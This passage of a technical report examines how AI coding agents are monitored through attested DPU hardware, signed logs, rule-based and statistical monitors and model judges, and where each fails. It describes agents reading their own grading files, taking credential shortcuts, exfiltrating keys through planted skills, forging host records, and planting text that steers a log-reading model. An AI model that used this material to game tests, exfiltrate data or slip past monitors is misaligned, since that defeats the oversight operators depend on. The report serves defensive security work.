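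An IETF record of the upload could contain the command, its output and the conversation that led to it. A TRACE record would contain a hash of the list of tool calls, so an investigator would need the list itself to learn about the upload. The hash only proves that nobody changed the list after the runtime made it. OPAQUE's chief executive therefore overstated what TRACE can do when telling Infosecurity Magazine that it lets companies "prove what they [their agents] actually did".

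In a TRACE record, the processor directly attests only to the measurement of the software it started. The runtime supplies the policy hash, enforcement mode, data classification and tool transcript. The processor does not check these claims, so they are only as reliable as the measured software. A separate verifier issues the verdict, and a careful reader would confirm it with that verifier.

The model fields need particular care because the attested hardware may not have measured the model's weights. *TRACE*'s sample record names Claude Sonnet 4.6, gives a hash of its weights and lists an AMD processor as the attested platform. Anthropic's customers normally reach Claude over a network and never receive the weights, so the processor running their agent could not have measured them. The hash by itself is therefore only an assertion.

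The sample's dates are also inconsistent, since its time of issue is in June 2025 but its link to the public registry is dated June 2026. This is most likely a mistake in the example, but a real signature would be valid even if it covered a wrong date.

In the IETF draft, every statement about the conversation is an assertion by the program that recorded it. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. The draft has an optional field for naming the recording tool separately from the agent. An operator could name a DPU monitor in that field, but the name alone would not prove that the monitor made the record.

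The draft does not chain entries. One signature covers the whole conversation, so removing an entry after signing would invalidate the signature. But the recorder signs only when the conversation ends or at set checkpoints. If an agent worked for six hours without a checkpoint, someone could edit its entries during that time without detection. No field links one conversation to the next, so a missing conversation would leave no gap in the record unless the operator had registered it with a transparency service.

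The draft puts a summary with the session's identifier, supplier and times in a header that the signature does not cover. Someone could change the start time there without invalidating the signature, so readers should rely on the times inside the signed record.

*TRACE* v0.1 supports Intel and AMD processors and NVIDIA's H100 GPU, but does not list BlueField cards. An operator could combine the two formats by writing the conversation in the IETF format and putting its hash in the TRACE record. An investigator would then have a record of the agent's actions and evidence of which software logged them, but the record of actions would still come from the runtime.

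## Turning records into a finding of deviation

A log lists what happened but contains no standard for judging it. A program can check a log for deviations only if someone has specified the intended conduct in a form the program can use. NVIDIA's claim that Sentry "validates that an agent operates according to its designed intent" therefore depends on such a specification. A request such as "find out why the build fails" leaves most of the agent's permitted conduct unstated. Operators can fill that gap in four main ways.

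| Standard | What goes in | The test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules | Lists of permitted or forbidden actions | Does this event break a rule? | Bad actions that someone foresaw | Harm done through permitted actions |
| Manifest of permitted software | Hashes of approved programs and libraries | Is this program on the list? | New or altered programs | Misuse of approved programs |
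| Statistical baseline | Records of past runs believed to be healthy | How unusual is this run? | Sudden changes, including ones nobody foresaw | Slow changes, and misconduct already present in the past runs |
| Model as judge | The task and the agent's actions | Does the model think the actions fit the task? | Actions that break no rule but don't serve the task | Errors that look plausible |

Explicit rules are the easiest to check and to explain. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) separates prohibitions from obligations. A single system call (a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file) can show that an agent broke a prohibition such as "Never read a private key", so a monitor can stop the act in progress. An agent could still meet an obligation such as "Use the developers' guidance" at any point before the run ends, so a monitor can usually report a failure only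 afterwards.

A manifest like the one Argus uses covers less, because it specifies which software may run but not what that software may do. If a script uses curl, a common file-transfer tool, to send a private key to a stranger's server, curl's hash still matches the manifest.

### Why a baseline suits repetitive work

Like a manifest, a baseline works best for a container that serves one model all day. The container contacts the same few addresses, so a connection to a new address is unusual enough to investigate. A baseline works less well for a coding agent, because its commands vary from task to task and can differ even when a task is repeated.

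Bühler and colleagues measured how much they differ. They ran 77 tasks three times each with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in the coding agent Codex, and recorded the commands, files and internet hosts that each run used. To compare two runs *a* and *b*, they worked out what share *p* of the activity each item accounted for, and computed

similarity = Σ min(*p*_a, *p*_b) / Σ max(*p*_a, *p*_b).

Suppose one run makes 80% of its connections to a package server and 20% to a code-hosting site, while another run splits its connections evenly between them. Adding the smaller share for each host gives 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and adding the larger share gives 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The similarity is the first sum divided by the second, or about 0.54. It ranges from 0 for runs with no hosts in common to 1 for runs with identical shares. The researchers averaged the results for commands, files and hosts.

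Runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.60. Adding runs from a very different task lowered the average to 0.30. The measure therefore distinguishes tasks fairly well, but runs still vary a lot even when the model, task and starting state are the same.

In one task, another model had to find invented references in a bibliography. Two of its three runs never used curl. The other used it 32 times, mostly because the agent tried ordinary web searches after its earlier lookups failed. All three runs passed the task's tests, but a baseline built from the two runs without curl would probably flag the other one.

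It is unclear whether that flag would be wrong. Two of the researchers reviewed 88 combinations of task and model in which every run had passed, and marked 16 for activity unrelated to the task. They marked the web search, although it seems a reasonable way to check a reference. In six combinations the agent had read the files that graded its work, which is much easier to call a deviation. The reviewers disagreed on only two of the 88, so people can apply a standard consistently even where others might dispute it.

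A baseline can still be useful if it covers something that stays stable across an agent's tasks. The coding agent's commands vary from day to day, but if it has never needed the customer database, its first attempt to open that database would stand out.

### One credentials file, three explanations

Suppose a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test called `test_upload`. During the session, a process on the host opens `~/.aws/credentials`, a file in which Amazon's cloud tools keep access keys. This invented example has at least three explanations:

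- **Ordinary test.** The test uploads a small file to a storage account set aside for testing, and the cloud library reads the key for that account.
- **Shortcut.** The test account lacks a permission, so the agent edits the test to use the company's production key. The test passes.
- **Theft.** A downloaded package contains a script that sends the credentials file to an outside server.

The DPU's records and the developer's request each provide part of the answer.

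| Source | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic record from Tower | The model's command to run the test, and any upload that followed, with its destination | Which process read which file on the host |
| Memory record from Argus | A Python process, its parent processes, the open credentials file and the connection's remote address | Which key the process used, and why |
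| Task description | The developer wanted the upload test to pass | What the agent did |

The memory record could look much the same in all three cases, because a Python process opens the same file each time. An upload to an unfamiliar server in the traffic record would reveal the theft. But without the memory record, the investigator might not know that the uploaded data came from the credentials file, especially if the script had encrypted it. The task description explains why a test might need a storage key. If the developer had asked only for a spelling correction in the documentation, opening the file would be suspicious in itself.

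Even with all three sources, an investigator may not be able to distinguish the ordinary test from the shortcut, since both contact the same storage service on behalf of the same task. The investigator also needs to know what each key gives access to. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) reports that Sysdig, a security company, treats reading a test environment's credential as noise but reading the key used to administer production as an incident.

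This problem is called the semantic gap, the difference between low-level events, such as opening a file, and what the agent was trying to do. Sysdig says its early data show about seven processes for every action in an agent's log. That ratio is plausible because a single test command can easily start several programs, but it comes from a product announcement that does not describe the agents or tasks measured.

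To join the records, an investigator can match Tower's connection by address and time with the one Argus lists for a process. The parent process numbers then lead back to the runtime, and the model's reply just before the chain began shows which command started it. This works well for one agent on a quiet server. If 50 agents start the same test within a second, the time helps little, and the investigator needs the container's identity or another label that the agent can't change.

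### Joining actions to the task

AgentSight (2025) automates part of this work. As Bühler and colleagues describe it, the system matches each agent action with the model message that led to it. A second language model then reads the combined record and decides whether something went wrong, such as a loop or an instruction that an attacker planted.

AgentSpy uses fixed rules instead of a second model. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every program it starts. Its security rules cover four kinds of event: reading secrets, changing files outside the workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining privileges, and contacting unapproved hosts. The rules can vary by task, since an operator can approve more hosts when a task needs, say, a package server.

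Bühler and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can consult. An attacker has added a script called `sync_cache.sh` to it. The agent's own log shows one successful command, but the system calls show curl opening a private key and then connecting to `drop.example.net`, which breaks one rule about secrets and another about hosts.

They then tested the rules on five attacks from an existing benchmark. They ran each attack five times with a malicious instruction in the skill and five times without it, for 50 runs in total. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that contained the instruction. The rules detected 14 of those 18 and raised no alerts in the other 32 runs.

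All four misses involved the same attack, in which a script added a malicious address to the project's settings for Git, a tool that stores and shares versions of code. The change stayed inside the workspace and sent nothing, so no general rule matched. The change would do harm only if the agent later sent code to that address. An operator could add a rule against new Git addresses, but some legitimate tasks need them.

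The test provides little evidence about attackers who know the rules and try to avoid them. AgentSpy's recorder also runs in the same virtual machine as the agent. Like other monitors that share a kernel with the agent, it avoids the gaps between Argus's scans but depends on the operating system being uncompromised, as Bühler and colleagues assume it is. An operator could apply similar rules to a DPU's records, which are harder to falsify but contain fewer events.

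### Moving a baseline to another model

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, compared statistical baselines with a model judge. At each step, Dubey's main monitor receives a numerical summary of the agent's output, its tool call and details such as errors. A small network trained only on healthy runs predicts the next step. The monitor turns the prediction error into a surprise score *z* and keeps a running total,

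*S*_t = max(0, *S*_(t−1) + *z*_t − κ),

where κ is an allowance for ordinary surprise. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold based on healthy runs.

For example, with an allowance of 0.5, a threshold of 2 and surprise scores of 0.4, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2, the running total goes from 0 to 0.5, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.3. The alarm therefore sounds at the fifth step, even though no single score is above 1.2. The running total lets the monitor detect a problem that builds up over several steps. In Dubey's tests, its advantage over a simpler method was largest when at least nine steps followed the start of the failure.

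The study covered 2,823 runs, 770 of which used live agents with real tools, according to its introduction. Dubey caused most of the failures on purpose, for example by making the agent loop, pulling it away from its goal or corrupting the results of its tools. The failures were mostly malfunctions, so the results may not apply to an agent that tries to hide what it is doing.

Dubey measured the monitor's performance by AUROC, the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on the model Qwen 2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with matching tasks, tools and planned failures, AUROC was 0.527 and the monitor flagged 75% of the healthy runs. After recalibration on healthy Llama runs, AUROC rose to 0.885.

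An operator who changes the agent's model should therefore expect to collect new healthy runs, and may also need to when a supplier updates the model without changing its name. Someone also has to confirm that those runs are healthy, because if the agent reads customer records without a reason during calibration, the monitor will treat that as normal.

A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee useful alarms. On AFTraj-2K, an outside collection of agent runs, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.745. But with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it detected only 4.8% of failures, and flagging one run in twenty at random would do about as well. On ATBench, which labels runs as safe or unsafe, it detected 31% of the unsafe runs. The detection rate was 51% when the agent used excessive privileges and 4% when it gave inaccurate information.

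The judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey had assumed that a judge would detect 90% of failures with 2% false alarms. In a test on 161 prompts, Gemini detected 54.8% with 5.2% false alarms. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the cases with corrupted data. The monitor caught every case of corrupted data in the same collection, so running both could find failures that either would miss alone.

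A judge costs much more to run than a statistical monitor, so an operator might use it only for suspicious steps. In Dubey's simulation, this kept 82% of the detection possible with a judge at every step, using about 8% of the calls. That figure relied on assumed error rates for the judge, and it fell to 43% with the measured rates. Text inside the log can also mislead a judge, a weakness that fixed rules largely avoid.

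Some of Dubey's best results came from simple checks that used neither a baseline nor a judge. One check used the tool results the agent had received to recompute the total it reported. In a direct comparison, such checks caught 60% of failures with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. Another check compared each tool result with the formats the tool can return, and raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. These checks work where a program can compute or define the right answer, which is possible for an invoice total but rarely for whether an agent should have opened a file.

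### What 99.7% means in the telemetry study

*Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) tests GAAT, a system that joins records from several agents. Each record includes the kind of data involved, the legal jurisdiction and the chain of agents that have handled the data. A policy engine checks the records against 25 rules.

Suppose an order agent passes a European customer's address to a shipping agent, which passes it to an analytics agent in the United States. A check on the first transfer finds nothing wrong, and a check on the second may not show that the address came from Europe. GAAT records the address's whole path, so the path can be matched against a rule that bars sending European personal data to the United States.

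The main experiment used five agents that processed online orders. Pathak and Jain ran it ten times, with 500 operations and 25 inserted violations in each run, for a total of 250 violations in 5,000 operations. They compared GAAT with four other systems.

| System | Violations prevented | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry records shown on a dashboard | 27.1% | 0.0% |
| Permission rules written in Amazon's Cedar language | 76.8% | 2.5% |
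| Separate checks at each agent, in the style of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| Central gateway that checks each request | 89.4% | 1.8% |
| GAAT | 98.3% | 0.9% |

Only GAAT had the chain-of-handling data, so the comparison mainly shows how useful that data is for catching violations that span several agents. Pathak and Jain also ran NeMo Guardrails with its default settings, and acknowledge that a version configured for several agents might do better.

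The headline figure of 99.7% comes from a separate set of 12,000 traces (records of operations). The system produced them over 48 hours without deliberate violations. Pathak and Jain did not report the other systems' results on this set. They describe the remaining 0.3% as about 37 violations. Since 0.3% of 12,000 is 36, the percentage appears to be a share of all traces, most of which may have contained no violation. If, for example, 600 of the traces had contained one, missing 37 would mean GAAT prevented about 94% of violations.

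It is also unclear what counts as "prevented". Pathak and Jain define it as blocking an operation before it finishes, but they measure GAAT's median response time of 127 milliseconds from the end of the operation's record, which in OpenTelemetry normally ends when the operation does. The dashboard system also supposedly prevented more than a quarter of violations, which is odd because it had no automatic enforcement and took about 15 seconds to detect a violation.

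GAAT's method for detecting missing records is more novel because it looks for events that the agent never recorded, which a hash chain cannot expose. GAAT learns the usual sequence of records from 8,000 normal traces. For example, an order-processing agent starts, validates the order, routes it and confirms it. GAAT then estimates the likelihood of each new sequence and raises an alert if it is too low. In tests, GAAT detected 92.3% of omissions, compared with 71% for a simpler method that counted records.

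Pathak and Jain set the alert threshold so that 5% of the normal training sequences fall below it. If later traffic resembled the training data, about one normal sequence in twenty would trigger an alert. The method also depends on agents following regular steps. A coding agent may skip a step because it found a quicker solution, and the skipped step would look much like a missing record.

Neither Dubey nor Pathak and Jain used attested hardware in their tests. Dubey's data came from software connected to the agent. GAAT's design stores the agents' signing keys in TPMs, but its evaluation includes no results from attested devices. Attestation could make such records more trustworthy, but the detection rates would still need testing with the records a DPU can produce.

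### Rare misconduct and false alarms

Suppose an operator runs a million agent sessions and one in 10,000 is bad. A monitor detects 95% of the bad sessions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Both rates are better than most in the studies above.

| | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Alerts | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, or about 0.9%. If each alert took ten minutes to review, the operator's staff would spend about 1,680 hours to find them. For a share *b* of bad sessions, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the share of real alerts is

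*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

GAAT's results depend on how common violations were in its test. They made up 5% of the operations, so by the same formula, a false-alarm rate of 0.9% would produce about 43 false alerts alongside 246 real ones. If only one operation in 10,000 were a violation, about 1% of the alerts would be real.

With detection still at 95%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 harmless sessions before half the alerts were real. Small tests cannot show that the rate is that low. When a monitor raises no false alarms in *n* harmless runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is about 9% for AgentSpy's 32 runs without alerts and 0.16% for Dubey's 1,825 healthy runs. Even a rate of 0.16% would mean about 1,600 false alarms in a million harmless sessions. To show that the rate is no higher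 than one in 10,500, a tester would need roughly 31,500 harmless runs without a false alarm.

A second check can reduce the number of alerts. If the operator sent all 10,094 alerts to a judge with the error rates that Dubey measured, and the judge's mistakes were unrelated to the monitor's, the judge would confirm 52 real alerts and about 520 false ones. About 9% of the remaining alerts would be real, roughly ten times the share before the check, but the judge would have dismissed 43 bad sessions.

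The operator could also run the monitor only on sessions with a particular warning sign. Suppose 10,000 of the million sessions open a credentials file, and 80 of the 100 bad sessions are among them. The original monitor would then raise 76 real alerts and about 99 false ones, so 43% would be real. The operator would not examine the other 20 bad sessions. Joining memory records to traffic records is useful in practice because it lets the operator narrow the set of sessions in this way, which makes a larger share of the alerts real.

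The result also depends on what the operator counts as bad. If that included minor detours such as an unnecessary web search, perhaps 5% of sessions would qualify. The monitor would then raise 47,500 correct alerts and 9,500 false ones. Staff would have even more alerts to read, and few of them would matter.

### What Sentry does after a flag

Besides fixed rules, Sentry can use AI models that classify the agent's communications and look for "behavioral drift", according to the AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's October post. These classifiers can run inline, examining each request before Tower forwards it, which can prevent harm but delays every request. They can also run out of band, examining a copy while the original goes through, so the result may arrive too late to prevent harm.

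HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* says Sentry also inspects the agent's reasoning. This may not always be possible. Bühler and colleagues note that some model suppliers return encrypted reasoning steps, which Tower could not read.

Hardwareluxx reports that, after a flag, Sentry can block a particular request or cut the agent's communications. Sentry can also quarantine and stop an agent that tries to cross its software boundary, according to Help Net Security. Blocking one request is less disruptive, but the agent keeps running and may try another route. NVIDIA lists a blocked action among the things that can lead an agent to stray from its task. Cutting the connection to the model leaves the agent unable to plan its next step, but a script already running on the host could continue until something on the host stops it.

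At the false-alarm rate in the example above, automatic quarantine would interrupt 9,999 harmless sessions to stop 95 bad ones. Sysdig's product can instead hold an action until a person approves it. GAAT has five levels of response, from allowing an action to isolating the agent, and moves up a level as an agent's violations accumulate. When Pathak and Jain replaced these levels with a choice between allowing and denying, false positives rose from 1.1% to 8.9% because borderline cases became denials. NVIDIA's public descriptions of Sentry mention blocking and quarantine but give no comparable figures for either.

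NVIDIA's main performance claim for Sentry's response is containment within milliseconds, but HotHardware says there are few details about what this means. The useful measure is the total time from the start of the bad action until it stops, including detection. GAAT took a median of 127 milliseconds from the end of a record to enforcement. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection can carry about 16 megabytes in that time, so a response that fast could interrupt the coding agent's 40-megabyte upload. But a private key takes up only a few kilobytes and could leave the server in a handful of packets, so only a check before the request leaves can stop its theft.

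As of early November 2026, there appear to be no public figures for how many deviations Sentry's classifiers detect, how many harmless sessions they flag or how long containment takes from start to finish. Dubey's results with a different kind of monitor suggest that even good figures from one model might not apply to another, so operators would probably have to measure the rates of missed deviations and false alarms on their own agents.

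## What can still go wrong when the monitor sits beside the agent

Sentry may be able to interrupt an upload within milliseconds because its BlueField card is in the same server as the agent. The card handles each request before it reaches the wider network, and it can read the host's memory over the server's internal connections. A network switch elsewhere in the rack can also block traffic, but it cannot read the host's list of processes, and most of the packets it handles are already encrypted.

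Because they are so close, the host and its monitor also depend on some of the same things, including a chassis and usually a power supply. Many servers also have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer for remote administration that can typically restart everything in the chassis. One team may administer both the host and the card, and in NVIDIA's design one company supplies firmware for both. Argus also takes its data from the memory of the host it monitors. A failure in any of these can affect the agent's machine and the evidence about it at once.

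### What "cannot tamper with or bypass" requires

NVIDIA claims that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the card's protections because the card is isolated from the host. Isolation is a good defence against an attacker who starts on the host, but the claim covers attackers in general, so it is true only if every condition in this table is met.

| What has to be true | What would make it false |
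|---|---|
| Every route out of the server crosses the card | A second network card, or a program exempt from inspection |
| The host's administrator cannot control the card | A card configured to trust the host |
| Attackers cannot reach any serious flaw in the card's software | A bug in the code that reads requests or host memory |
| Only authorised people can use the management interfaces | A stolen password, or a flaw in a BMC |
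| The vendor's firmware and signing keys are sound | A break-in at the vendor, or a dishonest employee |
| The host's memory contains accurate data | An attacker who controls the kernel |
| The rules are right, and nobody weakens them | A mistake, or an administrator's edit |
| Nobody tampers with the hardware | Someone with access to the server room |

The operator has to establish several of these conditions. For example, NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2025) deploys Argus in "Zero-Trust mode", which keeps the host's administrator from controlling the card. Setting this up requires following a long guide that NVIDIA wrote for experienced administrators. The narrower claim that taking over the host does not give an agent control of a correctly configured card is easier to defend.

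### When an attacker controls the card

A monitor has to process data that the agent produces. Tower reads the agent's requests, and Argus reads kernel structures that change with every program the agent runs, so an attacker on the host may be able to trigger a bug in either monitor.

In October 2026, Eclypsium, which sells firmware and hardware security, demonstrated on an NVIDIA platform that an attacker with access to a server's DPU can make an AI model give false and dangerous answers, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. Eclypsium's own account, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), describes the work as a partnership with NVIDIA. The attacker needs network access to the DPU or to a BMC, and the operator must have left certain security settings off. Eclypsium thinks the problem could affect other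 makers' hardware too. The monitor also runs on a DPU, so an intruder there might be able to change the agent's answers as well as falsify the log.

NVIDIA's spokesperson replied that the scenarios were hypothetical and already known to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. On most servers, the main such protection is the IOMMU, which NVIDIA tells Argus operators to put in passthrough mode or turn off. Other protections may fill the gap, but Scripps News does not report which ones NVIDIA meant. Operators who want both Argus and strong memory protection should ask NVIDIA how to combine them.

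Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) have a poor security record. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware and developed nine working exploits. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in one maker's BMC software to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Cyber Security News. Eclypsium found in 2019 that malicious BMC firmware could survive when the operating system was reinstalled and remain when the server passed to another customer.

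An attacker may also only want to shut a monitor down. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a flaw in DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA tool that reports GPU health and activity. NVIDIA rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 and published a bulletin on 28 July. Lava, the security company that reported it, had found more than 2,000 servers with the tool open to the internet, though only about a quarter also exposed the vulnerable feature. DCGM Exporter is not part of BlueField, and crashing a monitor is different from making it write false records. Still, Lava reproduced the problem with NVIDIA's official, unmodified version, so customers' settings were not the only cause.

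Attackers also target the vendor. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports that intruders on NVIDIA's Brev cloud platform in October 2026 may have obtained keys to customers' virtual machines. NVIDIA replaced the keys and said it had found no evidence of misuse. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly hit by another data breach* (2026) reports that in December a criminal group claimed to have stolen 650 gigabytes of NVIDIA data, including firmware material. The claim is unconfirmed, and NVIDIA said it found "no indication" of a breach after a similar claim in November. Stolen firmware documents would help an attacker look for flaws, but forging an update would require a stolen signing key.

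Operators can respond to a flaw in the card's software by patching it and attesting the card again. Suppose a vendor announces a flaw in the monitor on 3 November and the operator patches it on 12 November. New quotes then show which cards still need the patch. If every record can be traced to a quote that covers the monitor, an investigator can also identify the records that the flawed version signed. Their signatures remain valid, but for at least nine days an intruder could have controlled the program that made them.

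Nine days may be too long to wait before patching a DPU. SemiAnalysis' *most neoclouds suck at security* argues that open AI models have made it trivial for criminals to turn a published description of a flaw into a working attack. But operators have a reason to put off the patch, because restarting a DPU can interrupt the server's network connection.

### When a working monitor records false data

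A monitor can run exactly the approved software and still record false data if the host supplies it. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a logging protocol for AI agents that diagnose faults in cloud services. The protocol signs and chains its records, and in tests it detected all 500 alterations that the researchers made to stored data. But if the host had supplied a false number before the signing, the protocol would have preserved it unchanged. He and Yu state that their signatures authenticate what the instruments observed and accepted, and that the guarantee excludes compromised hosts and stolen keys.

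Labels inside the data have the same weakness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) discusses an earlier study of a simple check on where an agent's information came from. One planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The remedy was to link each tool result to the call that produced it and ignore any origin stated in the text. Tower could do the same by pairing each reply with the request it had forwarded.

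Investigators can also compare sources. Suppose the coding agent has taken over the host and changed the host's records to make the 40-megabyte upload look small. This time the rules allowed the upload, and the numbers are invented.

| Record | Where the number comes from | Size of the upload |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime's log | Program on the host | 2 MB |
| Argus | Kernel data in the host's memory | 2 MB |
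| Tower | Data that passed through the card | 40 MB |
| Network switch | Packets that reached the switch | 42 MB |

An investigator should count the first two numbers as one source, because both come from the host and whoever controls the host can change both. Counting all four separately would produce a tie. The switch's figure is slightly higher than Tower's because it includes packet headers and encryption overhead. A consistency check must allow for such differences, or it would raise an alarm on every transfer.

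### Choosing a second witness

The switch is useful in this example because it is a separate machine that keeps its own record of the transfer. That record can confirm the transfer's size, time and destination even if an intruder controls the DPU. NVIDIA also sells switches, so an operator who worries about NVIDIA's firmware would want a switch from another company.

Because Tower decrypts each message and encrypts it again, a compromised Tower could change the model's reply on its way to the runtime. The switch could not detect this, since both encrypted connections would still look normal. To make such changes detectable, the model's server can log a hash of each reply it sends, and the runtime can log a hash of each reply it receives. If the two hashes differ, either something between the server and the runtime changed the reply, or one of the two logs is false. Tower's own hash would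 help narrow down the cause.

When an outside company runs the model, its log is also beyond the operator's control. But the company may not keep the log for long or agree to share it. The log would also cover only calls to the model, so it would miss the upload, which went elsewhere.

Evidence stored elsewhere can also protect the log. In He and Yu's design, the program that collects records regularly sends a signed summary of the latest ones to separate storage, which reveals whether someone has cut the log short.

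Agreement between two sources is reassuring only if they would not make the same mistake. Suppose each source is wrong about a fraction *p* of events, and a share β of those errors has a cause common to all the sources. The chance that all *n* sources are wrong about the same event is then roughly

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1%, a common cause makes a large difference:

| Number of sources | All wrong, if errors are unrelated | All wrong, if a fifth of errors share a cause |
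|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 480 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 500 |

The third source adds almost nothing in the last column, because the common cause affects it as well. For example, Tower and Argus might both use one list to work out which agent owns which sandbox. If the list is out of date, both will attribute the upload to the same wrong agent, and so will any other tool that uses it. A shared clock can cause similar trouble when investigators match records by time. These figures describe accidental errors, but an attacker would look for the common cause, so the real risk could be much higher.

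### When text in the log steers the model that reads it

Many operators will use a language model to read their logs, since a rack of agents produces far more records than people can read. But agents choose much of the text in those records, including file names, command arguments and the paths of web requests. Outsiders can add text too, for example through a web page that the agent reads. Some of this text could contain instructions to the model that analyses the log, such as to treat an upload as approved. Attestation doesn't help, because the card did record that text.

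Shah and Kathrotia cite research showing that attackers can steer AI operations agents by manipulating telemetry. They also report that a leading model followed planted instructions in about a quarter of the test cases in an older benchmark of tool-using agents. Newer models may resist better, and the benchmark did not involve analysing security logs.

The damage depends on what the analysing model is allowed to do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on language models that help run networks and cloud services, and lists compromised operational evidence among the threats. The survey found fairly strong evidence for models that read data and diagnose problems, but much less for systems that change settings themselves. NVIDIA describes a system of the second type, in which AI analysis of BlueField's telemetry can adapt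 protections and enforce policies directly on the card. In such a system, a planted sentence that fooled the analysing model might loosen the rules for the agent that wrote it.

He and Yu address the problem by keeping free text out of the data that the model normally reads. Their protocol stores such text separately and puts only a reference and a hash in the record. Applied to the record of the upload, the idea might look like this invented example:

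```json
{
  "method": "POST",
  "decision": "deny",
  "path_length": 7,
  "path_ref": "sha256:51c8..."
}
```

The model can still learn that the card blocked a request, but it no longer receives the agent's choice of path as words. In He and Yu's tests, all 50 attempts to plant instructions failed in each configuration of the protocol. With no successes in 50 attempts, the 3/*n* rule means the true success rate could still be as high as 6%, and an attacker who had studied the protocol might find a method that He and Yu did not try.

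Sometimes the untrusted text is itself the evidence, as when an agent hides stolen data in the path of a request. Shah and Kathrotia describe a compromise in which a model reads the text but only fills in fixed fields, and ordinary rules make the decision. For instance, the model could answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" to whether a path contains encoded data. A rule could send every "yes" or "unclear" to a person, and no answer from the model could close an alert raised by another rule. An instruction planted in the text might still produce a false "no", so Shah and Kathrotia also recommend recording the model's prompt and answer for later review. They acknowledge that an attacker could flood the recorder with events or use a channel that it does not log.

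### When someone can open the server

The DPU's private key is inside hardware that someone with physical access to the server can attack directly. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, which covers protected virtual machines, excludes from its guarantees physical attacks, side channels (which leak secrets through effects such as timing or power use), and a compromised administrator of the attestation service. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) cite the 2025 TEE.fail research as evidence that attackers can break confidential computing at low cost. That research concerned TEEs, so it does not show that anyone can extract a BlueField card's key.

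Anyone holding an extracted key could invent a record on any computer and sign it. They could also answer a verifier's fresh nonce with a valid quote, so attesting again would not expose the theft. Even a firmware update, which gives a DICE device new keys, might not help, because a thief who has the device's built-in secret can calculate the new key too. The operator would have to stop accepting the card's certificate and replace the card.

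Someone has to notice the theft first. Two different records with the same sequence number would be a clue, as would a heartbeat from a card that was switched off at the time. The second witness, the switch, would also help, because its count would not match a forged record of a small upload. A thief in the same server room may be able to interfere with the switch, so a log at another site, such as the model supplier's, would be better evidence.

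### Timing a GPU that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues tried to detect remotely whether a GPU is busy, without relying on a secret key in the hardware, even if the owner has modified both the GPU and its host. This matters for AI governance because an owner could promise to use GPUs for one purpose and then secretly train or run another model on them. The researchers report that existing GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, keep no tamper-evident record of their use, and that an administrator of the host can reset or forge the usage counters.

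They consider four situations:

- Neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy.
- A TEE protects the host, but the GPU is untrusted.
- Both run in the vendor's confidential computing mode.
- The host is trustworthy, but the GPU is not.

The first is the hardest, and the researchers concentrate on it. A trusted computer elsewhere, the challenger, sends the GPU a puzzle containing a fresh random number, then checks the answer and how long it took. Where the host is trustworthy or has a TEE, the host can manage the test itself. If the GPU is doing other work, the answer arrives late. For repeated puzzles, the challenger calculates the average time per round, *T*, and accepts the result if

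*T* ≤ 1/λ,

where λ is the lowest acceptable number of rounds per second. At two rounds per second, for example, the average must be no more than half a second.

| Measurement | What the GPU has to do | What Monfared and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Search for an input whose hash is below a target | Times varied widely; a larger language model on the same GPU caused longer delays |
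| Delay function | Carry out a long series of squarings that it cannot do in parallel | Times were much steadier and still sensitive to other work |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | Larger models caused longer delays |
| Memory residency | Hash random data that the challenger placed in the GPU's memory earlier | Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory |

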